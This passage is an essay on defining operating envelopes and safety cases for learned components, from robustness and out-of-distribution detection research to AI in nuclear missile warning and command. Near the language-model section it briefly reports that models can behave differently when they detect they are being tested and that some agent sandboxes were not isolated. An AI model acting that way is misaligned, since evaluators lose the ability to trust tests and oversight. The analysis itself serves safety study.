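| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Best possible driver | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The longer task was possible, since the best driver could finish even ten jobs with certainty. The networks had presumably never learned what to do once the count of completed jobs, one of their ten inputs, exceeded the values in their training data.

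The envelope was precise and the proof was complete for five jobs, but the proof did not show how much margin each network had beyond five jobs. The margin ranged from almost none for Network 3 to two extra jobs for Network 2.

The experiment also shows why separately trained networks are not independent protections. Under majority vote, the five networks always finished seven jobs but never finished eight, which was worse than Network 2 alone. At nine jobs, all five failed every time. An engineer who multiplied their failure rates, as weapon designers do with independent devices, would have been badly wrong, because all five had learned from the same examples.

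Gross and colleagues did find that if the taxi could take any action that at least one of the five would choose, some sequence of those actions always finished ten jobs. But something still has to choose the right action each time. The researchers could identify the sequence because they had an exact model of the taxi's world, which engineers don't have for a city street.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

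The taxi networks behaved identically in one task but differently in the next. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues had found something similar in larger networks and called it underspecification, meaning that many different solutions look equally good given the training data. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the runs was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

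They also trained ten versions of a model to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the versions gave confidence scores that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well for camera types in the training data, but one version's scores matched much better than the other's for a camera type that neither had encountered.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a recent speech recogniser. They started six training runs from the same released model and gave each the same 460 hours of audiobooks. The seed could change only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. They measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the recogniser gets wrong.

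On unused audiobook recordings, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. An engineer who chose the run with the best audiobook score, the usual test, would have chosen the one that did worst on Common Voice. The error rates of three runs of a model four times the size differed by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

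The seed also affected who the system served badly. Among Black speakers, for whom the recogniser made the most errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between runs, while the usual margin of error, calculated from a single run, was only 1.76 points wide. When Ginjala and colleagues removed random switching-off, 78 percent of the spread in the main fairness measure remained. They think the order of the recordings was the main cause, but they did not control every source of randomness in the computers. Their study covers only English and one family of models.

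Retraining a learned system, even on the same data, is more like creating a new design than making another copy of a part. A factory can make a second weak link from the same material and expect it to melt at about the same temperature, but evidence about how one trained system behaves outside the test conditions may not apply to the next. A safety argument that relies on this evidence may therefore not hold after an update.

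### Small changes that reverse an answer

The changes described so far would be obvious to a person, but a network can also fail on an image that looks almost unchanged. An attacker searches for a small adjustment to the pixels that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In a common version of the test, the attacker may change each number that encodes the image by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each number can then take up to nine values, which allows up to about 10 to the power 143,640 variants of a single photograph.

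*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of such attacks, reduced nearly all ordinary image models to less than 10 percent accuracy. Engineers can make models more resistant by including attacked images in the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models trained this way with undefended ones. The table gives averages for three of his four groups:

| Images and largest change | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost through the defence |
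|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model's accuracy on unattacked images with that of an undefended model of the same or a similar design. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better. The most resistant CIFAR-10 model in the collection classified 93.6 percent of images correctly without an attack and 75.3 percent with one.

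These figures come from a deliberate search for the worst case. Rain and dirt aren't chosen to cause errors, so a bus detector will meet worst-case images far less often than the table might suggest. *Beyond Accuracy* also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack alters images noticeably enough for software to detect. The results still show that severity can't be measured by the size of a change, since a tiny adjustment can do more harm than a heavy shower.

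For some networks, engineers can prove that no small change to a given image will alter the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared ten networks that differed only in their seed, and found that the best and worst differed by 83 percentage points in how often such a proof succeeded. In an earlier experiment with 50 seeds, ordinary accuracy had varied by only half a point. A proof for one network therefore does not reliably carry over to its retrained successor, and engineers have to repeat it after every training run.

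### Learning to detect the unfamiliar

If a component can't be trusted outside familiar conditions, a runtime monitor might at least detect when conditions become unfamiliar. The monitor has to learn to do this without examples of the unfamiliar inputs that matter, because nobody has collected them.

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out conditions under which this is possible. Roughly speaking, they call detection "learnable" if some training method gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, within a stated range of possibilities. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. One condition that has to hold in the main cases they study is:

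lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

In other words, a single detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of input as two specialised detectors would.

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a blank camera frame makes up 10 percent of the familiar inputs and 10 percent of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single detector must either accept or reject the blank frame, so if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, it will be wrong at least 5 percent of the time. The training data can't be used to determine which choice is better, because they contain no unfamiliar inputs and no information about how common these will be.

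Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. However many examples a detector learns from, there are gaps between them, and inputs in those gaps could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved this for detectors of limited complexity, under certain conditions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture from that paper by showing that it doesn't help to remove the limit on complexity or to stop requiring that the number of examples needed be known in advance.

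One of the 2022 results is that, for detectors based on a standard type of neural network, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs (here, images) is finite. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, later proved the same result for AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one.

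Digital images meet this condition, because the number of possible images, 10 to the power 362,507, is finite. But the theorem only describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. A detector could, for instance, memorise its examples and reject every other image. In the worst case, it would keep rejecting good images until the number of examples approached the number of possible images.

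More useful guarantees need further assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable if a gap of known size separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detector accepts any input closer to a training example than the width of the gap and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the error still falls eventually, but engineers can't tell when they have enough data, which makes a safety case harder to write.

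If each measurement ranges over ten times the width of the gap, covering the whole region takes roughly 100,000 examples for five measurements and 10 billion for ten. Real data usually fill only a small part of such a region, which may be one reason detectors work better in practice than the worst case suggests.

The assumption of a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is more doubtful. Fog thickens gradually, so no gap separates the light fog in the training data from the dense fog outside it. An attacker's altered photograph is also very close to a familiar one. The theory is more favourable when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

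The choice of measure also affects how large a detector's drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs appears. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) studied software for distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. This task differs from a runtime monitor's, but the software also has to sort inputs unlike those it was built on. Detectors trained on one collection of texts did worse on others. The drop was much larger when they could wrongly flag only 1 percent of human texts than when performance was measured by AUC, which averages over all false-alarm rates.

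A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose its scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it catches half of the unfamiliar inputs. With an AUC of 0.90 and the same false alarm rate, it catches only 30 percent. If the monitor checks one image a second on a bus, a 1 percent false alarm rate produces 36 false alarms an hour. The engineers would probably want a lower rate, at which the monitor would catch even fewer unfamiliar inputs.

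### What the usual remedies leave unproved

Engineers can respond by using the component more narrowly. This is the strongest remedy where the inputs are few and measurable, because engineers can sometimes analyse the whole envelope, as with the taxi's five jobs. They still have to show that the system will stay inside the envelope and that they limited the right conditions. Restricting a speech recogniser to clear English recordings, for example, may not be narrow enough, because audiobooks and Common Voice could both fit that description.

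Another response is to train on broader data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence for it in *LAION-C*. They point out that models trained on huge collections of web images now score so well on older tests such as ImageNet-C that the tests are becoming less useful. The web already contains blurred and badly compressed pictures, so it is unclear whether the models cope better with unfamiliar damage or have seen this damage before. Li and colleagues therefore invented six new kinds of distortion. These significantly challenged current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

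More varied data also helped in speech recognition. With 460 hours of training data, the random seed affected the fairness measures more than the design setting under study in 23 of 30 comparisons. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training set to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, it did so in only 6. Quantity alone may not be enough, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the spread between seeds by 37 percent.

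Training on broader data can raise a model's scores without making it less sensitive to changes in the data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared models that make predictions from tables of data. Models first trained on real tables rather than artificial ones scored highest on both familiar and changed data, but their scores did not fall any less than the others' when the data changed. The average fall was small, about 0.019 in AUC, where a perfect score is 1.

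Simulation can produce varied training data quickly, but not always the kind of variety needed. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that produces 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. It also warns that recognisers trained on simulated images tend to do poorly on real measurements. Enlarging a data set doesn't show which conditions are still missing from it.

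Monitoring can catch some of what the other measures miss, but engineers can measure its success only on the unfamiliar inputs they thought to try. An alarm is also of little use unless the system can respond safely. The bus can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing would be more dangerous than continuing.

Limits on outputs come closest to the weapon designers' approach, because they don't depend on recognising what went wrong. If a separate, simple device keeps the bus below 10 kilometres an hour, the bus can stop within about three metres, assuming half a second's delay and firm braking. The limit holds whether the detector fails because of snow, bad training or an attack. But if the detector misses the pedestrian entirely, the bus won't brake, and the limit only makes the collision less severe.

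Limiting a learned system to a few permitted outputs does not necessarily make it safe. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks can give only five pieces of advice, yet one of them, "clear of conflict", is dangerous when another aircraft is close ahead. A weapon that doesn't work is safe, but engineers of other systems have to show that every situation has at least one safe permitted output and that the system will choose it in time.

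With language models, more things can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new tools, laws, dialects and styles of hostile prompt, and compares keeping such models reliable to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed one. When a model acts through software as an agent, engineers also have to check that the limits on its access work. In 2026, developers reported that some test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to use, even if the test reproduces the tasks accurately.

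## Applying the method to nuclear warning and command systems

Missile-warning systems have to detect a kind of attack that has never happened and not react to anything that only resembles one, so their designers also need a list of conditions. Two well-known false alarms, both in systems with no learned components, arose from conditions the designers seem to have left out.

### The moon and the clouds

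In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US Air Force wrote the requirements for a chain of radars facing the Arctic. In *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, Ray writes that the network had to work in all weather and reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but his summary of the requirements doesn't mention the moon.

The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Its radars swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, so a climbing missile would cross the lower and then the upper. Four days later, the rising moon crossed both beams and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command.

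The moon is about 80 times farther away than the radars' estimated range, which may be why nobody thought of it. But a radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, during which the radar sends dozens more pulses. The radar can therefore match the echo to a more recent pulse and show an object much nearer than the moon.

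NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. The object had also taken 20 minutes to get from one beam to the other, while a missile's whole flight would last 33 to 46 minutes. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, agree that the computer predicted no impacts, and add that the bomber command also treated the alarm as false. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, a figure that appears in neither official history.

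Engineers then kept moon echoes out of the computer, but test equipment and vehicles near the antennas caused other false alarms. Satellites and their fragments later set off both beams, until engineers installed another filter in July 1961. Only one or two satellites had been in orbit when the Air Force wrote its requirements, so part of the list was out of date within four years.

The 1983 alarm is harder to explain. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker shortly after midnight on 26 September when his satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

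According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth instead of looking straight down, which reduced false signals from natural sources. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that this precaution backfired. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, and at a shallow viewing angle the atmosphere absorbs much of it. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors. The analysts call this speculation based on their own work, so the cause is less certain than in 1960.

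If they are right, the designers had considered sunlight, clouds and viewing angle, but had missed one combination of the three.

Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing unusual. His main reason was an assumption about American strategy rather than the sensor, and it would have misled him if the United States had begun with a small attack.

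### An envelope for a learned classifier

Suppose engineers wanted to train a classifier that takes infrared images from a satellite and reports whether they show a missile attack. A first draft of its operating envelope might look like this:

| Condition | What engineers can measure | What they must simulate | What an adversary can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor state | Noise, faulty pixels, pointing errors | Damage during a nuclear war | Whether to interfere with the sensor |
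| Viewing geometry | Angles between sun, satellite and ground | Launches from places never used for tests | Place and time of launch |
| Weather | Cloud height, cover and brightness | A mass launch in each type of weather | Which weather to launch in |
| Known launch types | Brightness and duration of test flights and space launches | Hundreds of missiles at once, or a new type | Number, timing and type of missile |
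| Background events | Fires, volcanoes, meteors, reflections | Combinations that nobody has recorded | Whether to imitate a launch |
| Data path | Delays, faulty messages, test data | Loss of several links during an attack | Whether to insert false data |

The geometry is the easiest part to specify because orbits and the sun's position are predictable. If engineers thought to consider sunlight reflected from clouds, they could calculate every time of year at which it might reach the sensor.

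The data path is on the list because of two later American false alarms, described in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live displays. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some zeros with 2s in messages giving the number of missiles launched. A classifier trained on perfect images might not handle either fault.

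Test launches provide some real data. Wainstein and colleagues report that another American warning system, which used high-frequency radio, detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches of intercontinental missiles in 1966 and 1967. Even if it had detected all 210, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 1.4 percent. A mass attack could also differ from peacetime tests in size, launch sites and timing. Engineers would have to simulate it, so the classifier would learn their assumptions about how an enemy would attack, and a real attack could involve a severe distribution shift.

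Data recorded when no attack is under way are plentiful, but they provide limited evidence about rare false alarms. A satellite that takes one image every ten seconds produces about 3.2 million a year. To show that the system would raise at most one false alarm in ten years, engineers would need about 95 million independent images without an error, or 30 years of data. But successive images are nearly identical, so they are not independent. A dangerous alignment might also occur on only a few days a year, and images from June would not show how the system responds to sunlight in late September.

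As with attacks on stored weapons, past frequencies are a poor guide to an adversary's choices. For example, records of how often clouds cover a missile field don't show how often an enemy will wait for cloud.

### Why silence is not a safe state

Unlike a weapon, which is safe once its weak link has melted, a warning system has no safe inert state. If it gives no warning of an attack, leaders lose time to decide and bomber crews may not take off in time. Wainstein and colleagues call radar warning critical to the bombers' survival and give 15 minutes as the standard warning time for crews on ground alert. If the system raises a false alarm, leaders might launch missiles at a country that has not attacked.

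The designers could add a third output, "outside the envelope", which a runtime monitor would give when the sun is in a dangerous position. This would be useful on a quiet day if other sensors were working. But Wainstein and colleagues point out that the American radars could be spoofed, blacked out or attacked, and that commanders could treat such events as possible signs of an attack. Officers might therefore interpret the loss of a sensor as a warning.

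The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the daily chance rises to one in 100 during a severe crisis, about 91 percent of alarms are real. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge the prior chance of an attack using information from outside the sensor.

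Making the response reversible is safer than relying on the classifier to always choose correctly. Commanders can recall bombers after takeoff, but not missiles after launch. In June 1980, a false alarm led American bomber crews to start their engines. This was dangerous but reversible, and commanders called off further action after the warning sensors showed no attack.

A country can also reduce its need to act on a warning. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that eliminating missiles in vulnerable silos would reduce the risk from false indications of attack, since nobody would have to launch those missiles before an attack destroyed them. He doesn't argue for or against eliminating them. Like attaching Trident warheads after loading, this would remove a dangerous situation without requiring anyone to calculate its probability.

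### Maintenance prediction and Lin's criteria

Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, argues that the risk of AI in the nuclear enterprise depends on how it is used. He gives six conditions that make a use less risky and cites predictive maintenance as a low-stakes example. The table applies his conditions to the warning classifier and to a model that predicts when a delivery vehicle's parts will fail.

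| Condition | Maintenance prediction | Warning classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Usually, since an error wastes a part or delays a repair | No |
| Similar commercial uses | Yes, in aircraft and factories | Partly, in detecting fires from space |
| Time for human review | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Clear correct answers | Inspectors can examine the part | Available for test launches, but not for a mass attack |
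| Separable from the rest | Staff can return to a fixed schedule | Only if other sensors and trained staff remain |
| Ways to limit the worst outcome | Inspections and spare parts | Other sensors and recallable bombers, but no recallable missiles |

Engineers can specify a fairly complete envelope for maintenance prediction. The inputs might be a pump's age, temperature, vibration and hours of use, each within a measured range. If a reading falls outside its range, staff can ignore the prediction and replace the pump on the usual date.

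This reasoning is weaker for a weapon's own safety devices. These devices rarely fail, so the model would have few failures to learn from, and inspectors may have to destroy a part to check it. A sensible rule would allow the model's predictions to move an inspection earlier but never to postpone one.

Lin's conditions usefully direct attention to a particular task. However, he treats a use as less risky if one or more of them hold, and more advisable as more of them hold, while accepting that they have no common scale. A designer could therefore satisfy five of them with a system that might still help start a nuclear war. The conditions would work better if some of them became compulsory when the stakes are very high, especially time for review and a way to limit the worst outcome.

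Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data during the 1979 alarm would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one, because realistic test data include everything a real attack would produce. Whether it would have depends on where the test data entered the system. About a minute before the president's national security adviser planned to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. An AI would have had the same contrary evidence if it was connected directly to those systems' sensors, but not if it received only the contaminated data, so the envelope has to specify where each input comes from.

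### Whether to exclude AI altogether

Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes a stricter position in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). She wants nuclear command systems to be as simple as possible and built using only the most rigorous methods. She concludes that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited", and that designers should replace software with hardware where the hardware is easier to assure.

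Her main argument is that accidents can happen without any part failing. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a normal burst of noise as they unfolded. The software treated the noise as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Each part worked as designed, but the designers had not considered how the parts would interact. Testing each part separately could not have shown that the spacecraft was safe.

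The moon alarm fits this argument well, since the radar correctly detected a real object. If the reflection theory is right, the Soviet satellite also correctly detected bright light. But a ban on learned components would not have prevented either alarm. Leveson credits conservative engineering for most of the success in avoiding disaster, yet in 1983 Petrov's judgement and a second type of sensor mattered more than the satellite system's design.

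A ban must also clearly define what it covers. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) describes a workshop where participants reported that the United States already used "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, to combine early-warning data from several command centres. Such software can also be hard to assure, but engineers can at least read its rules.

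Engineers have proved useful properties of small collision-avoidance networks, so not every learned component is "unassurable", but the warning classifier does seem to be. Like the bus's pedestrian detector, it has to recognise something that nobody can define mathematically, and tests can't replace the missing examples. There is therefore a strong case for excluding the classifier from any role in which people must act on its output alone.

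### The influence of supporting systems

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, warns that even a complete ban on AI inside the command system would not cover the intelligence tools, conventional sensors and language models that shape what leaders believe before anyone consults a nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many other networks feed into them.

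Suppose a language model's inaccurate summaries of intelligence reports lead officers to believe that the chance of an attack has risen from one in a million to one in 100. With the invented warning figures, they would then think a false alarm 91 percent likely to be real, instead of about 0.1 percent. The classifier might be well inside its envelope, and an audit of the warning system would find nothing wrong.

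Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would help leaders recognise when two apparently separate reports come from the same model. It would be less effective for a summary written for another purpose and then repeated, and Shanahan acknowledges that such influence can spread without attribution.

Shanahan also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its command systems. This conflicts with the 2025 workshop's account of early-warning software, though this may be partly because the workshop counted programmed rules as AI, while Shanahan seems to mean mainly newer, learned systems.

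### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that promises of human control can create a false sense of security. They want nuclear states to agree instead on a measurable result, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. Their model is civil nuclear regulation. In 1986, the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, without prescribing which safety devices would achieve it.

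Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with an error and follows it through each safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI produces false threat data ten times a year. Other systems fail to correct one error in 100, officers miss one in 100 of those that remain, and one in 1,000 of those that get past both leads to a launch. The yearly risk is 10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is ten times the proposed ceiling.

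The officers' failure rate applies only to errors that the other systems have already missed, and these may be the most convincing ones. People also tend to trust computers too much, especially under pressure. Tests with obvious mistakes would not show how often officers miss these errors. If they miss half of them, the risk rises to one in 20,000 per year.

The historical record can't show that the risk is below the ceiling either. The United States has operated missile-warning radars for 66 years without an accidental nuclear launch. Treating those years as comparable trials gives a 95 percent upper bound on the annual probability of a launch of about 4.5 percent, some 450,000 times the ceiling. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the ceiling applies to one system, one country or the whole world. Walske's engineers had to settle a similar question before their one-in-a-million limit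 made sense.

Leveson would object to the calculation itself, because probabilities of failure assume random events, and software doesn't fail at random. A fixed classifier that mistakes a certain reflection for a missile will do so whenever it receives the same image. Engineers can still calculate the probability that it will receive such an image, but only if they know which conditions the system will meet and how often.

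Showing that a system meets the ceiling therefore requires a defined envelope of conditions. An event tree based on the 1957 requirements could have had branches for meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it would have had none for the moon, so the moon would have added nothing to the total. Even a good envelope would support a claim only about the conditions it lists, not about an enemy's choices.

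Saltini and Pan admit that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of relying on human control alone. Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is easier to test. Engineers could run the same recorded and simulated events through the warning process with and without the classifier, using real officers, and compare the mistakes. They would still need a good list of events but would not have to prove an absolute risk of one in 10 million.

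### American law and policy on human control

The main published American commitment, which Lin quotes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the assessment of warnings, but Lin considers the scope unclear. He describes an automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation to the president. A human would still make the decision, but without any independent information.

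Congress stated as policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The policy protects the steps after the decision more clearly than the information that leads to it, and it sets no test for a warning system.

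International commitments are similarly general. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was not binding. A draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

The military nevertheless plans to use more AI. In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or measures for judging where AI should be used in nuclear command systems. They also pointed out that leaders could gain more time to decide in other ways, such as by changing doctrine.

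In January 2026, the Pentagon issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption across the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), published in March after a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warned that testing was falling behind the development of new uses. It called for explicit limits on AI in launch decisions and for fresh review and testing before a support tool takes on a more sensitive task. It also recommended testing people and machines together for false alarms and deliberate manipulation, since officers may accept an error they would have caught without the machine.
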